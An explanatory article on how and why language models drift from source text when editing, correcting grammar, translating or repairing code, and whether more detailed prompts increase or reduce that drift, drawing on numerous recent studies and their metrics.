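# Why more detailed instructions can make language models drift further from source content

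## What does it mean for a model's output to drift from its source?

Large language models are programs that learn from large collections of text and then produce text in reply to written instructions. People often use them to rework existing writing, for example to correct an email, shorten a report, or put a leaflet into plainer words or another language. The text the user supplies is the source text, and the instruction that goes with it is the prompt. Users normally expect the output to keep the source's content. Drift is any change to the source's content or wording that the task did not call for, including additions, omissions and shifts of meaning.

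For tasks that start from a source text, the usual advice to write a more detailed prompt has a mixed record. Extra instructions reduced drift in some experiments and increased it in others. The results differ partly because experimenters counted different things as drift, and partly because they added different things to the prompt.

### One paragraph, three corrections

Suppose a user writes "Correct the grammar" above this invented paragraph, which contains three errors:

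> The clinic tested the new pump on 40 patient last spring. Most of them was satisfied, but two reported pain, and the trial do not prove that the pump is safer than the old one.

A restrained copy-editor would fix "patient", "was" and "do", and stop there:

> The clinic tested the new pump on 40 patients last spring. Most of them were satisfied, but two reported pain, and the trial does not prove that the pump is safer than the old one.

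This is a minimal edit, the smallest change that fixes the errors and leaves everything else as it was. A model might instead return:

> Last spring, the clinic trialled the new pump with 40 patients. Although most were satisfied, two reported pain, and the trial does not prove that the pump is safer than its predecessor.

Here the model has changed parts of the text that needed no change. That is over-editing, which grammar researchers call overcorrection. A more polished reply might run:

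> Last spring, the clinic successfully tested its new pump on 40 patients. Most were satisfied, only two reported minor discomfort, and the results suggest that the pump is safer than the old one.

The upbeat version reads well but misrepresents the source, which reports pain, not minor discomfort, and declines to draw the conclusion that the upbeat version draws. Faithfulness is the degree to which an output says what the source says, without adding or omitting anything, apart from the requested change. The over-edit is still fairly faithful, unlike the upbeat version. The upbeat version's more cheerful tone is also a side effect, which is a change in a property of the text that the user did not ask to change.

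Such errors happen in practice. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models revise student essays on self-driving cars. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America was not ready. When asked for a grammar edit, Anthropic's Claude Haiku returned "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and deleted "perhaps". The edit reversed the student's comparison, although the sentence still concludes that America is not ready. The model also had an expert's comments on the draft, so it is harder to tell which of its other changes the prompt invited.

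Whether a change counts as drift depends on the task. *JFLEG* (2017), a collection of corrected sentences, distinguishes minimal edits, which change one or two words to fix an immediate error, from fluency edits, which may reorder or rewrite a whole clause. A user who asks for natural-sounding English is asking for fluency edits. In *Precision–Recall Trade-off on the Inference Level for LLMs in Grammatical Error Correction*, Staruch and Graliński (2026) give the example of a learner who wrote "using vary ways". A cautious corrector would change this to "various ways" and a liberal one to "various methods". Staruch and Graliński argue that learners are better off with few, reliable corrections, because a wrong one teaches them something false, while native speakers mostly want a system to catch everything they overlooked.

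### Prompts, constraints and thinking

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's request, usually by an application's developer. A constraint is one separately checkable requirement in a prompt, such as a length limit, a glossary term or a tone. A preservation instruction is an explicit instruction to leave everything else in the source unchanged. Many models also have a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning, called the reasoning trace, before its answer.

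### Counting changes and comparing meanings

The simplest measure of drift is edit distance: the number of words (or other units) that one must insert, delete or substitute to turn one text into another. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives a figure between 0 and 1. Some of that distance is legitimate, since the errors had to go. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, solved this for computer code by planting small bugs in 400 working programs, so that they knew the smallest repair in advance. They then subtracted it:

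excess distance = d(model's output, source) − d(minimal repair, source)

The same calculation applies to the clinic's paragraph, which has 35 words. The minimal edit changes three of them, a distance of 0.09. The over-edit needs 15 changes, a distance of 0.43, so its excess is 0.34. Deleting the word "not" from the minimal edit produces an excess of only 0.03, but it reverses the paragraph's most important claim, that the trial does not prove the pump safer.

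For code, excess distance agrees well with human judgment. When three experienced developers compared pairs of repairs for faithfulness, the measure matched their choice in 96.9% of the cases where they reached a majority. In a separate audit of 100 repairs with high excess, Zhu and colleagues found unnecessary edits in 82.3% of the cases they could decide, and valid alternative fixes in the rest. But every repair in these comparisons had already passed the program's tests, which screen out many changes of meaning, and prose has no such tests.

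Researchers use embedding distance to try to measure changes in meaning more directly. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers called a vector, and texts on similar subjects tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity and equals 1 when their directions are identical. Abdulhai and colleagues used embeddings to show how far whole essays moved under revision. Researchers can also treat side effects as movement in a direction nobody requested.

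The similarity score follows wording closely. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which two long, nearly identical sentences scored 0.96, and negating one of them raised the score to 0.98. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a working safety check meant to block rewrites that strayed too far from an instruction. It blocked none of 56 rewrites that broke the meaning. One of them changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96, while the check only blocked scores below 0.60. Frias's test sets are small and come from a single project, and the better embedding models in the audit could often distinguish a reversal from a paraphrase when both shared equally many words with the original. Still, a high similarity score is poor evidence that a rewrite has kept the claims in the original text.

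An entailment check is a more specific test, in which a trained classifier judges whether one text follows from the other. The classifier has to check both directions. The model has added nothing if the output follows from the source, and has left nothing out if the source follows from the output. A summary that omitted the two patients in pain would pass the first check but fail the second. The weakness of this method is that the classifiers can be unreliable. One that Frias tried separated faithful from unfaithful rewrites fairly well on one set of texts (0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) but scored 0.53 on texts from a separate writing session.

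Researchers therefore often use a model judge, a language model that grades an output against its source. Judges can recognize a paraphrase and explain an objection, but their grades need checking against human ratings. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, 2026) compared a judge's grades with those of native speakers of five languages. The correlation between them ranged from 0.73 for Khmer to 0.87 for French on how well a translation kept the meaning, and fell as low as 0.54 on how well the tone suited the purpose. Each language had one human rater, and the judge may share a bias with most of the translating models because they came from the same company.

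### Scores for translation

The most trusted translation scores come from people. Under the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scheme, professional translators mark each error and its severity. A minor error generally adds 1 point and a major error adds 5 (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025, *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*), so a passage with two minor errors and one major error scores 7. Lower scores are better. The translators also assign each error a category. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), which applies MQM to subtitles, uses accuracy, fluency, style and terminology. Only accuracy errors are plainly failures of faithfulness, so a translation can score worse because of clumsy phrasing alone.

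Human marking is slow, so most experiments use models that predict human ratings. The two that recur are COMET, a family of metrics where higher scores are better, and Google's MetricX, where lower scores are better because it predicts MQM points. MetricX scores traditionally run from 0 to 25.

Older versions of these metrics were bad at detecting missing text. In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) cut sentences or trailing words out of translations and checked whether the metric scored the damaged copy worse than the intact one. The 2023 version did so 58% of the time, only slightly better than chance. The new version, trained on artificial examples of such faults, did so at least 96% of the time.

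COMET scores can also mislead when the prompt asks for a particular tone. When Merx and colleagues added a description of the audience to the prompt, COMET scores fell in all five languages while the model judge's scores rose. The gap was widest for conversation and social media, where the reference translations were rather formal but the prompt asked for informal ones. A drop in COMET after a change of prompt may therefore mean only that the model did as the user asked.

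### Scores for grammar correction

Grammar researchers compare a system's edits with those of a human expert. Precision is the share of the system's edits that match the expert's, and recall is the share of the expert's edits that the system found. The standard score combines the two:

F0.5 = (1 + 0.5²) × precision × recall ÷ (0.5² × precision + recall)

Suppose two correctors edit a text with 40 errors. An eager corrector makes 50 edits, of which 30 are right, for a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.75. A cautious corrector makes 25 edits, of which 20 are right, for a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5. When precision is weighted more heavily than recall, the cautious corrector scores higher, 0.714 to 0.625. With equal weights (the F1 score), the eager one scores higher, 0.667 to 0.615. Ng, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *The CoNLL-2014 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction*, chose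 to favor precision because users lose faith in a checker that proposes wrong corrections, and mind less when it misses an error.

This makes F0.5 sensitive to over-editing. In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) report a precision of about 0.20 for a small Llama model on web text with few errors, so about four in five of its edits matched nothing in the reference.

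An unmatched edit can still be good, though. Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, examined 1,730 corrections in which a trained GPT-4o differed from the expert. Two model judges, with people settling their disagreements, rated 74% of them as good as the expert's version or better. Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, compared human rankings of correction systems with those from ERRANT, the usual tool for matching edits. The correlation was weak, at 0.39, and fell to −0.58 when the comparison included two sets of fluent human rewrites.

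Both results show that F0.5 understates quality. They do not show that it overstates over-editing, because a rewrite can be good English and still change more than the user asked for. Metrics that don't use the expert's version do not settle the question either, because they have trouble detecting overcorrection, according to *JELV* (2025).

### What a fair test requires

To show that detailed instructions *cause* drift, an experimenter has to change only the prompt and keep the source text, task, model and settings the same. Comparing the long and short prompts that people happen to write is not enough, because people may well write longer prompts for harder texts. The experiment by Zhu and colleagues comes close to isolating the prompt's effect. They gave each model the same broken programs twice, once with a plain request to fix the function and once with the same request plus a clause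 about keeping as much of the original code as possible. They also reworded the prompts and repeated the runs, which was sensible because a model's output can vary with the wording and from run to run.

A measure of drift has to separate changes the user requested from other changes. If a prompt asks for a friendlier letter, the friendlier tone is a success, and only a lost date or an invented promise is drift. Merx and colleagues scored translations separately for preserving the meaning and for suiting the stated purpose. The judge was always given the description of the purpose but not told whether the translating model had received it. The two scores usually rose and fell together, but they differed by more than 20 points out of 100 in 12% of the translations that people rated. One Khmer translation got full marks for meaning and 50 for tone, with the comment that it was "too harsh".

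Experiments need to control for prompt length separately, because a detailed prompt contains more words as well as more demands, and either could cause a loss. The clean way to do this is to pad the short prompt with text that contains no instructions until it is as long as the detailed one. Adding other material is a partial substitute. Merx and colleagues also tried sample translations and the surrounding paragraph in place of the description, which at least shows whether any extra text would have had the same effect.

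These controls matter because "a more detailed prompt" can mean three different things. The clinic's user could lengthen "Correct the grammar" by mentioning that the paragraph will appear in a newsletter. That adds no explicit requirement, though it may lead a model to write in a livelier style. The user could also add constraints, such as a formal tone, "device" instead of "pump", and a limit of 30 words. Since the corrected paragraph has 35 words, the limit forces some shortening, so the prompt is partly responsible for any lost facts. Or the user could state the same task more precisely: "Correct the grammatical errors and leave every other word as it is." This prompt is also longer than the original, but it permits fewer changes. In the code experiment, the added clause cut average excess distance by about a third.

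When added detail does increase drift, three things may explain it. The first is instruction overload, where each added instruction makes the model less able to satisfy all of them, including the requirement to preserve the source. The second is objective confusion, where added instructions or trained habits steer the model toward a goal other than reproducing the source's content. The third is reasoning-induced elaboration, where written reasoning produces ideas, inferences or alternatives that end up in the output.

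## How much do models change a text when the instruction is short?

A one-line instruction leaves most decisions to the model. Models told to revise or rewrite a student's essay changed far more of it than the student did, while models told only to correct the grammar changed much less. The amount of drift therefore depends a good deal on which short instruction the user gives.

### Student essays under one-line instructions

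Abdulhai and colleagues used essays by 86 university students, who each wrote a draft for or against self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert commented on every draft, and the student then revised it, so each essay has a human revision to compare with the models' versions.

GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised the same first drafts under five instructions of one or two sentences each. The "general" instruction was to revise the essay, and the "grammar" instruction was to revise it for grammar. Another asked the model to expand on the ideas, and a fourth asked it to finish an essay from its first paragraph. The "minimal" instruction was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." In the main results, the models also saw the expert's comments.

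Abdulhai and colleagues measured the change in vocabulary with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word occurs in two texts. It ignores word order, is zero when the texts use the same words equally often, and rises as their word frequencies differ more. The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. General revisions by Claude Haiku, which distorted the essays least of the three models, averaged 0.476. Many of GPT-5 mini's revisions scored above 0.7.

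The models also changed the mix of word types more than students did. Students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. In the models' general revisions, adjectives rose by 57 to 90% and pronouns fell by 40 to 60%, which reflects a move from personal experience toward impersonal argument. The changes were nearly as large in the "minimal" revisions, where adjectives rose by 40 to 87% and pronouns fell by 31 to 56%.

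The wording of the prompt explains much of the apparent disobedience in that last result. The prompt didn't include the word "minimal". It told the models to rewrite the text and limited the length, but didn't ask them to leave anything alone. The vocabulary scores are consistent with this explanation, since the "minimal" revisions averaged 0.57 to 0.62, more than Haiku's general ones. These figures are good evidence of how models respond to a plain request to rewrite, but not of how they respond when a user asks for the smallest possible edit.

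Some revisions also changed the conclusion. Abdulhai and colleagues show this in the grammar edit that reversed a student's comparison of benefits and drawbacks, and again in a general revision by GPT-5 mini. In the second case, the student listed four objections to self-driving cars, then judged that the benefits were greater. The model reduced the objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation. It then called continued investment and deployment "the responsible course", a recommendation that the student's paragraph doesn't make. Abdulhai and colleagues describe such changes as frequent, but they give examples rather than a count.

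The human baseline is also imperfect, because students revising their own coursework may change too little. The comparison shows that the models depart from ordinary practice, and the examples show that some of these departures misrepresent the author.

### Grammar edits, with and without expert comments

Of the five instructions, the grammar one is closest to "Correct the grammar" in the clinic example. Abdulhai and colleagues ran every instruction with and without the expert's comments. They used two embedding models, one from Google and a small open one called MiniLM, to measure how far the essays moved. The two models have different scales, so the numbers in the table can be compared within a row but not between rows.

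| Instruction (embedding model) | Reviser | Shift without comments | Shift with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (Google) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.033 |
| Grammar (Google) | GPT-5 mini | 0.013 | 0.042 |
| "Minimal" (MiniLM) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.347 | 0.312 |
| "Minimal" (MiniLM) | GPT-5 mini | 0.240 | 0.294 |

Given the grammar instruction without comments, Gemini shifted the essays by 0.039 on the MiniLM scale and GPT-5 mini by 0.051. These shifts were about a ninth and a fifth, respectively, of those the same models produced when told to rewrite. A short instruction for a narrow task can therefore keep a text fairly close to its source, although reversing a single claim would barely change the embedding.

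Adding the comments roughly tripled the shift for grammar edits. For the "minimal" rewrites, it reduced Gemini's shift by a tenth and increased GPT-5 mini's by more than a fifth. Models added emotional words in both conditions, however, and added fewer when they had the comments. Abdulhai and colleagues say the comments help restrain the models' tendency toward a common style. Their appendix supports this for emotional language, but only partly for meaning.

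Neither result isolates the effect of detailed prompting. The experts had commented on claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model given those comments with "revise this essay for grammar" was asked to do more than fix grammar. Some of the extra change in the grammar edits was probably a response to the comments, and arguably requested. The emotional-language result is harder to discount, and it counts against any general rule that more guidance means more drift.

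### The author's voice

A revision can keep an author's argument and still stop sounding like the author. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, measured this side effect with programs that guess who wrote a text. They trained the programs on blog posts, workplace emails and news articles written before generative AI, then tested them on other texts by the same authors, before and after a model had rewritten them. An idiolect is a person's characteristic way of using language, and the Idiolect Erasure Rate is the loss of accuracy:

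erasure rate = accuracy on the original texts − accuracy on the rewritten texts

When the instruction was to rewrite for clarity and professionalism, the more style-sensitive program, LUAR, went from identifying the author correctly 81.5% of the time to 15% on blogs by 50 people, and from 71.3% to 18.8% on email. On news its accuracy fell by only one point, because each journalist covered a particular beat and the topic still identified the author.

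Correcting only grammar and spelling lowered scores far less than a full rewrite did. On blogs, a simpler program that relies on short sequences of letters and words lost 5 points after grammar-only edits and 38.5 after the full rewrite. On email, the grammar-only loss was 3.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero with 80 messages.

Malik and Awan also tried an instruction to improve the writing while preserving the author's voice. It reduced the simpler program's loss, but LUAR still lost most of the signal. "Improve the writing" lets a model change a lot, and the clause about voice did not limit the changes enough. However, the rewriting model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable one might follow the voice instruction better. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash erased nearly as much under the full rewrite (58.5 and 60.5 points on blogs), but Malik and Awan give no such figures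 for them under the voice instruction.

Not all of the loss is drift, since a user who asks for a professional tone is asking to sound different. The same caution applies to an experiment by Uluslu and colleagues (2026) on identifying a writer's native language, described in the survey *Authorship identification under domain shift*. Grammar correction that also allowed fluency edits lowered the identifying program's score by 24 points, and paraphrasing lowered it by 60. Learners' mistakes are clues to their first language, so even a perfect correction would remove some of the evidence.

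### Losses over a chain of edits

Damage is hard to count in essay revision because there is no single right answer. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, avoided this problem by pairing each edit with its reversal. In one task, a model splits an organisation's accounts into files by expense type. In a new session, with no memory of the first, the model merges the files back into one list ordered by date. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference is damage.

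Laban and colleagues chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, on documents from 52 fields, including recipes, subtitles, crystallography and computer code. They wrote a separate scoring program for each field. The recipe program, for example, extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, treats 200 g of butter and 0.2 kg as the same, and penalizes a change from 200 g to 800 g. The scores below are the percentage of the original that survived, for six of the 19 models.

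| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

A model could score well on this test by returning the document unchanged. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 individual edits by whether the model had attempted the instruction, regardless of whether it succeeded. The model had carried out all or part of the instruction in 93.8% of cases. The figure was 82.3% among the round trips with the worst scores. But about one edit in six was only partial, and partial edits are easier to undo, so the scores may be slightly too high.

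Most individual chains degraded suddenly, although the averages suggest slow erosion. Many round trips were almost perfect, and then a single one would lower the document's score by 10 to 30 points. Drops of at least 10 points accounted for about 80% of the damage. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains and 55% of GPT-5.4's had suffered at least one. A user who checks one edit and finds it clean has therefore learned little about the next one. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it, which is probably harder to notice.

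Results differed greatly between fields. With Python code, 17 of the 19 models kept at least 98% of the content after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. Tools for reading and writing files and running code did not help. GPT-5.4 finished at 68.3 with them and 71.5 without. Laban and colleagues used basic tools, and better ones might help.

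The prompts normally included 8,000 to 12,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of related documents that the edit did not require. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8, though the difference after the first round trip was only 0.4 points. Extra text can therefore reduce faithfulness even when it contains no instructions for the task. The length of the document being edited mattered more. GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% of those of about 10,000.

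These tasks are harder than proofreading. Many require the model to reorganize a whole document, and such edits did more damage than local ones. Laban and colleagues did not compare brief instructions with detailed ones, so their study gives a baseline for drift but doesn't show how detail affects it. The baseline is also changing quickly. Among the versions they tested, the final score rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o, released in November 2024, to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026.

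### Exact copying

A model that returns a whole edited document has to reproduce every passage that should stay the same. If models can't copy reliably, some drift is unavoidable regardless of the instruction.

*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang et al., June 2026) tested whether five leading models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could copy long strings exactly. Some strings contained only two symbols, such as 0 and 1. Others were lists of 200 to 500 measurements in a repeating pattern, which the model had to turn into a Python list. All five models failed on a substantial share of the strings, and their accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer inputs. Two of the models ran with thinking off, and a third ran with it set low.

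Wen and colleagues chose strings full of repetition. In a separate test with three of the models, they repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then flipped some symbols at random. The models copied less accurately when the string was more repetitive, with more of its blocks left intact.

As an explanation, Wen and colleagues suggest that models mix two ways of copying. One is to keep track of position, as a program normally would, and write the 500th symbol by looking up the 500th symbol of the source. The other is to match context, by finding the place in the source that resembles the last few symbols written and then writing whatever came next there. Context matching works well when each short stretch of text is distinctive, but in a repetitive string the same stretch occurs in many places, and the model can continue from the wrong one. Wen and colleagues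 found signs of both methods in the attention patterns of a small model that they trained to copy, but this does not show how GPT-5.5 copies.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, support the emphasis on repetition. They found that leading models copied random strings almost flawlessly but often wrote too many or too few letters when the source was one letter repeated many times. They also prove that certain simplified models must fail at this because they calculate with limited precision. Once a run of identical letters is long enough, one more letter no longer changes such a model's prediction, so a model that correctly writes the last letter of the run will then write another. The proof does not cover the method of encoding position that most current models use, but small models with that method also failed on long runs.

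Weaker models, at least, can also make errors without repetition. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had 11 open models copy lists of long decimal numbers into a program. About 41% of the runs with 100 numbers were perfect, but none of the 4,400 runs with 300 or 500 numbers was. A steady rate of small errors does not explain such a sharp drop. The best model copied 100 numbers perfectly every time, and even a model that got one number in a thousand wrong should copy 300 perfectly about 74% of the time. Haque and colleagues suspect that some models hit a limit on output length or stopped early, but they did not have the output lengths to confirm it.

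In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) used texts closer to everyday documents, asking models to reproduce specified passages from contracts, scientific articles and code. The models made frequent errors. They sometimes replaced a word with a plausible alternative partway through a passage, and sometimes kept copying past its end. The researchers reduced the errors with a method that controls copying while the model writes. The three models they examined most closely are small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

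Poor copying probably explains little of the drift in the student essays. Ordinary prose rarely repeats itself for hundreds of words, so models should usually be able to copy it by matching context. The grammar instruction also changed the same essays far less than the instruction to rewrite did, which shows that the models could reproduce most of the text when the task called for it. Repetition doesn't seem to explain the damage that Laban and colleagues found either, since models did better on documents with more repetition and structure.

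## Do detailed prompts make models correct more than they should?

When the right output is nearly the same as the input, a longer prompt usually reduces over-editing if the added words limit what the model may change. Added instructions to hunt for errors, or hints about where errors might be, have tended to increase it. The evidence is strongest for bug fixing, where researchers changed only the prompt, weaker for grammar correction, and weakest for repairing scanned text.

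### Small bugs and large repairs

Models preserved Python code better than almost anything else in the round-trip tests by Laban and colleagues, but those tests specified the edit. When a user asks a model to fix a bug, the model has to decide what is wrong, and many models also change a good deal of correct code.

Zhu and colleagues used a script to plant the bugs in their 400 Python functions, which average about ten lines. The script made one or two changes to each function, chosen from a list of 14 kinds, such as turning "less than" into "less than or equal to", shifting the end of a loop by one, or reversing a sort order. The researchers kept a damaged function only if it failed the tests that the original passed. Half of the functions can be fixed by changing a single token, and none needs changes on more than two lines.

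Zhu and colleagues gave 20 models a function that needed only one line changed. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 that validated the inputs, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. The tests required none of this. Among the models that fixed the function every time, the typical repair added between 2 and 60 lines, depending on the model.

The plain request ended with "Fix and complete my function", and the longer one added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The table shows the average excess distance of the repairs that passed the tests.

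| Model | Plain, no thinking | Plain, thinking | With clause, no thinking | With clause, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.327 | 0.395 | 0.285 | 0.226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.157 | 0.159 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.275 | 0.265 | 0.210 | 0.218 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.152 | 0.149 | 0.080 | 0.079 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.101 | 0.094 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.079 | 0.060 | 0.049 | 0.033 |
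| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.070 | 0.075 | 0.056 | 0.059 |

The more restrained model also fixed more functions. Under the plain request, Opus 4.7 fixed about 92% of them, while GPT-5.5 fixed about 82% and changed four times as much unnecessary code. The word "complete" may have encouraged some of the additions, but it cannot explain the difference in results between the two requests, because both contained it.

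The preservation clause lowered excess distance in all 50 combinations of model and thinking setting. It also raised the average success rate from 81.5% to 83.7% and reduced the extra branching and nesting in the repaired code. The models that over-edited the most generally improved the most, while Opus 4.7 had little room to improve.

Stricter wording reduced the excess further. On Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, the plain request gave an excess of 0.123, and the clause reduced it to 0.074. Asking for the smallest possible patch reduced it to 0.035, and a limit of three changed lines reduced it to 0.024. The model fixed 79% to 81% of the functions with each of these prompts. A three-line limit is safe on this benchmark because no bug needs more than two changed lines, but it could prevent a proper repair of a larger bug.

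Thinking made no consistent difference. Zhu and colleagues ran 19 models with thinking and with little or none. Under the plain request, the average excess was lower with thinking for 11 models and higher for 8. With the clause, it was lower for 12 and higher for 7. With thinking, GPT-5.4 changed more code under the plain request and less under the request with the clause, as if thinking made it pursue either goal more thoroughly. Four other models showed the same pattern, but another four showed the reverse, by small margins. The averages cover slightly different sets of functions because each includes only the repairs that passed.

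Some of the excess edits changed how the code behaved. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify 530 heavily over-edited repairs from five models. Nearly two thirds added broad checks or fallbacks, and a similar share rewrote the solution instead of patching it. About a third changed the function's outputs or side effects while still passing the tests. For example, one function was meant to write one record per line, but GPT-5.5's repair made it write a single list. The figure for changed behavior is the least certain, because five models asked to apply the same categories agreed only moderately on that one.

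Over-editing seems to be largely a habit, because training can remove much of it. Zhu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with reinforcement learning, which scores each of a model's many attempts. A repair that passed the tests scored 0.1 minus its excess distance, and a failed repair scored −0.2, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scored worse than a broken one. The trained model fixed 78% of functions with kinds of damage that were not in its training data, with an excess of 0.050. When the score rewarded only passing the tests, the excess was 0.189.

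Training the model to imitate correct minimal repairs worked less well. The model trained this way fixed 93% of functions with familiar kinds of damage but only 46% of those with unfamiliar kinds, and its general coding ability dropped sharply. The habit learned through reinforcement learning also carried over to real Java bugs, where excess distance fell from 0.114 to 0.060. However, the small model fixed only about 7% of those bugs before and after reinforcement learning.

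### Stating a goal or listing the edits

Grammar correction is harder to judge than the fix for a planted bug because people disagree about what needs correcting, and models tend to correct liberally. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) attributes this to their training. Models learn first to predict probable text and then to follow a wide range of instructions, and both stages incline them to produce fluent text even when the task calls for a minimal edit.

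In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) tested whether more detailed prompts could keep seven models from overcorrecting. The shortest prompt, two sentences long, asked the model to fix all grammatical and spelling errors and to copy any sentence without errors. The second asked for minimal, precise edits, with no paraphrasing or stylistic improvements. The third added a list of allowed edits to those instructions, covering the 25 error types that the scoring tool ERRANT recognizes, with a short example of most. They also added eight sample corrections to the second and third prompts. Two of the samples needed no change.

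The table gives percentages for two of the models on BEA-2019, a standard collection of learners' writing.

| Prompt | Opus 4.6 precision | Opus 4.6 recall | Opus 4.6 F0.5 | Sonnet 4.6 precision | Sonnet 4.6 recall | Sonnet 4.6 F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix all errors | 57.6 | 51.1 | 56.2 | 49.6 | 53.8 | 50.4 |
| Minimal edits | 70.2 | 30.7 | 55.8 | 65.6 | 31.9 | 54.2 |
| Minimal edits, error types | 67.9 | 33.9 | 56.6 | 63.1 | 34.0 | 53.9 |
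| Minimal edits, samples | 66.1 | 40.6 | 58.8 | 63.1 | 37.4 | 55.5 |
| Minimal edits, samples, error types | 66.5 | 41.3 | 59.3 | 62.7 | 36.5 | 54.8 |

Stating the goal reduced unwanted edits, raising precision by 13 points for Opus and 16 for Sonnet. It also lowered recall by more than 20 points for both models, so they missed over two thirds of the expert's corrections. For Opus, the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. The sample corrections recovered part of the lost recall with little or modest loss of precision and improved the overall score more than the list of error types did.

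Karpo and Chernodub's figures suggest that, without samples, the list partly encouraged models to edit more, although they describe it as a boundary on what the model may edit. Dividing recall by precision cancels out the number of matching edits and shows how the total number of edits changed. By this measure, adding the list to a prompt without samples increased the total by about 14% for Opus, 11% for Sonnet and 7% for the small open model Qwen3-8B.

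The content of the list may explain this. It includes wrong choices of noun, verb and adjective, along with complex errors that need "minimal paraphrasing", and almost any rewording could fit one of these categories. When the prompt already had samples, adding the list barely changed the number of edits by Opus or Sonnet. It raised the scores of Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro in that case, and lowered those of the other four commercial models. Opus gained only half a point, which may be due to chance because Karpo and Chernodub ran each configuration once.

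Narrower rules helped more. Karpo and Chernodub used Claude Opus 4.6, with some human guidance, to revise the longest prompt separately for four models. Claude examined the remaining mistakes, proposed one rule or example at a time, and kept a change only if the score improved. For Gemini 3 Flash, it replaced the 25 error types with a plain list of what to fix and what to leave alone. The new prompt banned synonyms, allowed added commas only after certain introductory words, and included the warning "Every unnecessary edit is a mistake." Precision rose from 55.8 to 65.5, recall fell from 53.1 to 42.4, and F0.5 rose from 55.2 to 59.0.

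With the same prompt, the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.3 on the BEA-2019 test set, up from about 56 with the two-sentence prompt. The best single model trained specifically for the task scored 78.7. Better prompts were not always longer. The revision for GPT-4.1-mini also dropped the list of error types, and shrank from 1,122 tokens to 920.

A set of rules that suits one model can make another correct far too little. With Gemini's prompt, Qwen3-8B found only 7% of the expert's corrections. Some of the improvement also comes from fitting the prompts to the preferences of BEA-2019's annotators, such as when they add a comma. On the older CoNLL-2014 texts, the revised prompts lowered the scores of three of the seven models, though by less than a point each.

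### More sentences, fewer edits to each

Karpo and Chernodub also kept the instructions fixed and varied how many unrelated sentences the model corrected in one request, from 1 to 120. They had introduced batches to save time and money, but larger batches also made most models more cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 34% of sentences unchanged when given one at a time and 51% when given 120 together. Its precision rose from 59.0 to 64.9, while its recall fell from 52.5 to 37.8. Its overall score was highest with 15 sentences per request, but by less than a point over single sentences.

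The effect did not appear in every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made slightly more edits per sentence in the largest batches, and Gemini 3 Flash's editing hardly changed. Qwen3-8B edited too little in batches of 120, leaving 81% of sentences untouched and finding only 11% of the expert's corrections.

Karpo and Chernodub suggest an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its input. The weights add up to one, so a longer input leaves less attention for each sentence. The model might then direct its attention to obvious errors and stop polishing the rest. Karpo and Chernodub did not test this, and the drop in recall shows that the models also missed more of the errors the expert had marked. The models may simply have done less work on each sentence.

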